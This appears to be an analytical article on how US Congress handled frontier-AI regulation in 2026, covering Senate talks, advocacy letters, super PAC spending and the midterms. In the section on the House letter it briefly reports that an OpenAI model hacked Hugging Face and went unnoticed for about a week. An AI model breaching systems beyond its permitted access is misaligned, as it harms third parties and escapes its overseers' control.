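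The draft would have given developers of the most capable models a "duty of care" to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, though the meaning of "reasonable" was still unsettled.

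The talks ran into trouble almost immediately. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, aired her concerns publicly on 9 September (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The House had only one week of sessions left before the election on 3 November, and the Senate had three. On 14 September President Trump said the government already had the powers it needed. Thune was more hopeful. He told Kight that the threats "are real" and that Trump was "not really dug in" against rules (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

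On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committee and that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. He had already told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the election "would be impossible".

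By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed that their talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

Around 23 October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a report by the Washington newsletter Punchbowl that the three had come close to a deal, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the talks had already stalled once over disagreements between the parties. If the report is right, one company had enough influence to delay a bill that the Senate majority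 leader was helping to write.

### Two letters in the same week

On 15 September, seven House Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders of both parties. Don Beyer led the letter, and Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu signed it. They wanted the House to take up AI oversight bills immediately, and cited incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. They noted that OpenAI had taken roughly a week to learn that its own model had hacked Hugging Face. They called such events "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, and the House left a day early for a recess that lasted until after the election.

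A day later, twenty organisations wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in a letter that ARI (2026) published. The signatories included most of the American safety groups that lobby, such as Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed, as did five individuals, among them the New York assemblyman Alex Bores. They set out what they called the minimum a federal law should contain:

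- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should audit advanced models, and the audits should be mandatory.
- States should remain free to pass stricter laws.

The reported Senate draft only partly met these demands. It included a legal duty and government auditors, but it left open who would decide what counted as reasonable care, and it would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own laws.

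The groups also opened their case with "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents". Lobbyists were using the incidents as their main argument, so lobbying and incidents are harder to treat as rival explanations.

### Who paid for the election campaigns?

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. AI industry investors and executives launched one called Leading the Future in August 2025. Its main donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

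Its founders copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which spends heavily against candidates who oppose the industry and supports friendly ones in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how they divided the work: an affiliate called Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and a non-profit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

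The rival network, Public First, is organised in much the same way, and ARI's president, Brad Carson, helped to found it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributed half of the $80 million Public First had raised to Anthropic, so the company may have given a second $20 million over the summer.

The published figures for the two sides appear to conflict. According to a Politico count reported by the Israeli news site Ynet (2026), groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million on the midterms and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Yet Leading the Future had announced $140 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a third set of figures.

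| | Industry side | Side favouring regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Money announced | $140 million (Leading the Future) | $80 million (Public First) |
| Midterm spending, NDTV Profit | At least $54 million (Leading the Future) | More than $63 million (Public First) |
| Midterm spending, Politico via Ynet | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

Most of the confusion comes from comparing money raised or promised with money spent. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised the $140 million, while NDTV Profit describes it as "committed". The network also claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but its main super PAC reported only $50.1 million of that to the Federal Election Commission, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The other $75 million or so may have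 gone to affiliates and the non-profit, or donors may have only pledged it.

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the network's main super PAC still held $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Adding up the spending of all three committees risks counting that $20 million twice.

Politico's totals also seem to leave out some kinds of spending. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. That is so close to Politico's $27.9 million for the industry side that Politico may have counted little besides primaries there. Public First's own total is larger than Politico's figure for all groups that favour regulation, but it may include gifts to other committees, such as $3 million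 for one that supported Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. Ynet also puts the July breach in September, so its version of Politico's numbers may also contain errors.

Supporters of regulation probably outspent the industry, but by less than Politico's figures suggest. The margin is about 17 per cent on NDTV Profit's figures, and Public First itself supplied the larger number.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

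Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him. His defeat was the industry's clearest success of the year, and it could have discouraged other politicians from regulating AI.

But Public First spent $15 million to help Bores, and Politico put total spending by his pro-regulation supporters at $19 million. He lost despite having about twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Either the attacks were unusually effective or something else decided the race, and one primary isn't enough evidence to tell which.

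Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. The victory did not seem to frighten other politicians away from regulating AI. Three months after the primary, dozens of members of Congress were competing to propose AI rules.

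### The midterms and the new caucus

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

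That question combines two subjects, and many voters probably had the second, data centres, in mind. According to Ynet, no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in 2026. More than forty communities voted to restrict data centres. Voters angry about noise and higher electricity bills may not have thought about frontier models. HR NEWS also notes that polls before the election did not place AI high among the issues that decided people's votes.

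Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Beyer lead the group, and that they cited the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic as the reason Congress needed to understand the risks better. The members intend to help write bills and to assess what went wrong after an AI incident, but a caucus is an informal group and can't mark up a bill.

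The Democrats had not agreed on a plan by early December. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted a select committee on AI because people thought "we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming House committee chairs were lobbying against a similar panel in their chamber, which would have taken work away from them. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, had not taken a position. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not agreed on the main contents of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

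### Does the richer side usually win?

The best-known study of whether lobbying moves Congress suggests that it usually doesn't. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently been working on, which gave them 98 issues, including many that never made the news. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002, a period that included a change of president.

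Policy did not change at all in four years on about six in ten of the issues. The side with more money was barely more likely to get what it wanted. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together, so there are commonly large companies on both sides. Another is that current policy already reflects earlier fights. If a powerful industry won those, it has little left to ask for and can concentrate on defending what it has.

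Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one. Opponents need to stop it only once, whether in committee, on the floor or at the president's desk. Raising doubts about its side effects, as Paul did with his question about doctors, may be enough. Lawmakers can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so most proposals wait, even good ones.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that when policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Pressure can build for years without effect until an election or a crisis brings enough attention to overcome the resistance all at once.

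So far 2026 fits the first half of this pattern. Wealthy interests funded both sides, with Anthropic on one and OpenAI's president on the other, and existing policy survived. Whether a large change will follow is still unknown. The study predates super PACs, which first appeared in 2010, so unlimited election spending may work differently.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

Lobbying alone does not explain Congress's shift well. Anthropic and Meta spent about as much on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 as in the third, and Sam Altman was already touring the Capitol in early June. Yet no leader supported a bipartisan draft that month, even though its text had been published. In September, after the breach and the resignation, the Senate majority leader was negotiating a bill himself.

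Campaign money is no better at explaining why Congress moved. The two big networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped, according to an analysis by The Intercept relayed by HR NEWS. Congress became active months after most of that spending.

Politicians also didn't reliably do what their supporters wanted. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Leading the Future backed Obernolte in his June primary. He went on to introduce the FRONTIER Act and sign the September letter. In the Florida governor's race, both networks ran advertisements for Byron Donalds, who endorsed state AI laws.

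The networks' win records are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of the 41 were in safe seats. Public First looks for candidates who already agree with it. In July it announced $15 million for a dozen Republicans in Congress whom it considered supportive of AI security, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. If those members vote for AI rules in 2027, they might have done so without the money.

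Money could have mattered more in preventing a law. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", and friendly senators can withhold those votes without explaining why. There is no evidence that the network's spending caused the September impasse, but such an effect would be hard to detect.

Of the three explanations, AI incidents best fit the timing of Congress's actions, and lawmakers cited them in the House letter and again when they launched the caucus. Those statements are somewhat weak evidence, since members rarely admit that a lobbyist or a donor persuaded them. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter AI rules, also thinks the breach and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. His view is slightly better evidence, because an advocate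 has some reason to credit advocacy instead.

Still, incidents don't automatically lead to legislation. Anthropic's decision in the spring to restrict a powerful model and the government's order in June both alarmed some senators, but neither produced a serious negotiation. The September alarm was bigger but did not produce a markup in the Senate. To pass a law after an incident, Congress also seems to need a text that the main negotiators can accept and enough days in session to pass it.

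### Did earlier lobbying decide what the bills said?

The events of July and September could show Congress that AI was dangerous, but not whether to require audits, which department should enforce them or what to do about state laws. Lawmakers took those answers mostly from proposals that predated the breach, including Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme, Moran's incident reports and the audits in Obernolte and Trahan's draft.

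Safety groups and companies had both promoted many of these ideas for years. The clearest sign of lobbying in the Senate talks is Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had given to a few congressional offices. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to see in bill form what Anthropic had been advocating for months.

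Anthropic's draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and would have replaced some state rules with federal ones. Reuters had described much the same combination in the Senate negotiations on 11 September. The senators may have taken it from Anthropic, or Anthropic may have written its draft to suit the senators. The reported dates don't show which. The two texts were closer to each other on state laws than either was to the letter from the twenty groups.

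The groups may have had more effect after the election. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. This is the third demand in the September letter, and ARI and its allies had campaigned in her state over the preemption clause in her earlier draft. But Democrats won the election between that campaign and the rewrite, and with a large majority they have less need to offer Republicans a limit on state laws. The change also risks losing Obernolte's support, because he had not agreed to it.

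In November a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia renewed worries about sales of AI chips to China. Congress already had several bills on the subject, and members quickly revised them for inclusion in the annual defence authorisation, a must-pass bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. When the September alarm came, by contrast, the senators working on a bill still disagreed over their draft.

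Wiblin concludes that advocates should write good bills before the next shock, because members will have little time to think once it comes. The Center for AI Policy had the same plan in 2024. The votes are somewhat easier to find in the new Congress. If every Democrat votes for a bill, it needs four Republican senators to reach 60. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get them without another incident at least as shocking as the last.

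### Did the alarm help the AI companies?

Some critics thought the September panic suited the companies well. Wimbish and Dayen pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the moment to argue that the largest developers should be allowed to coordinate on slowing down. They saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to write their own standards, which they called "cartelization". Competitors that agree to limit their output normally risk breaking antitrust law. Gold (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to protect AI companies from that law.

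Conservatives including Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks had the opposite suspicion, and shared posts that questioned whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI policy, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon said leaving was his own decision.

The companies probably did not want the alarm itself. AI stocks fell worldwide on 14 September after industry leaders called for a slower pace, and Altman gave up on taking OpenAI public in 2026. The breach also led to a Senate investigation of OpenAI.

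The companies did try to take advantage of the alarm once it had started. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." Later that month, the leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Two weeks before the accord, the groups had warned the Senate in their letter that voluntary commitments would not be enough.
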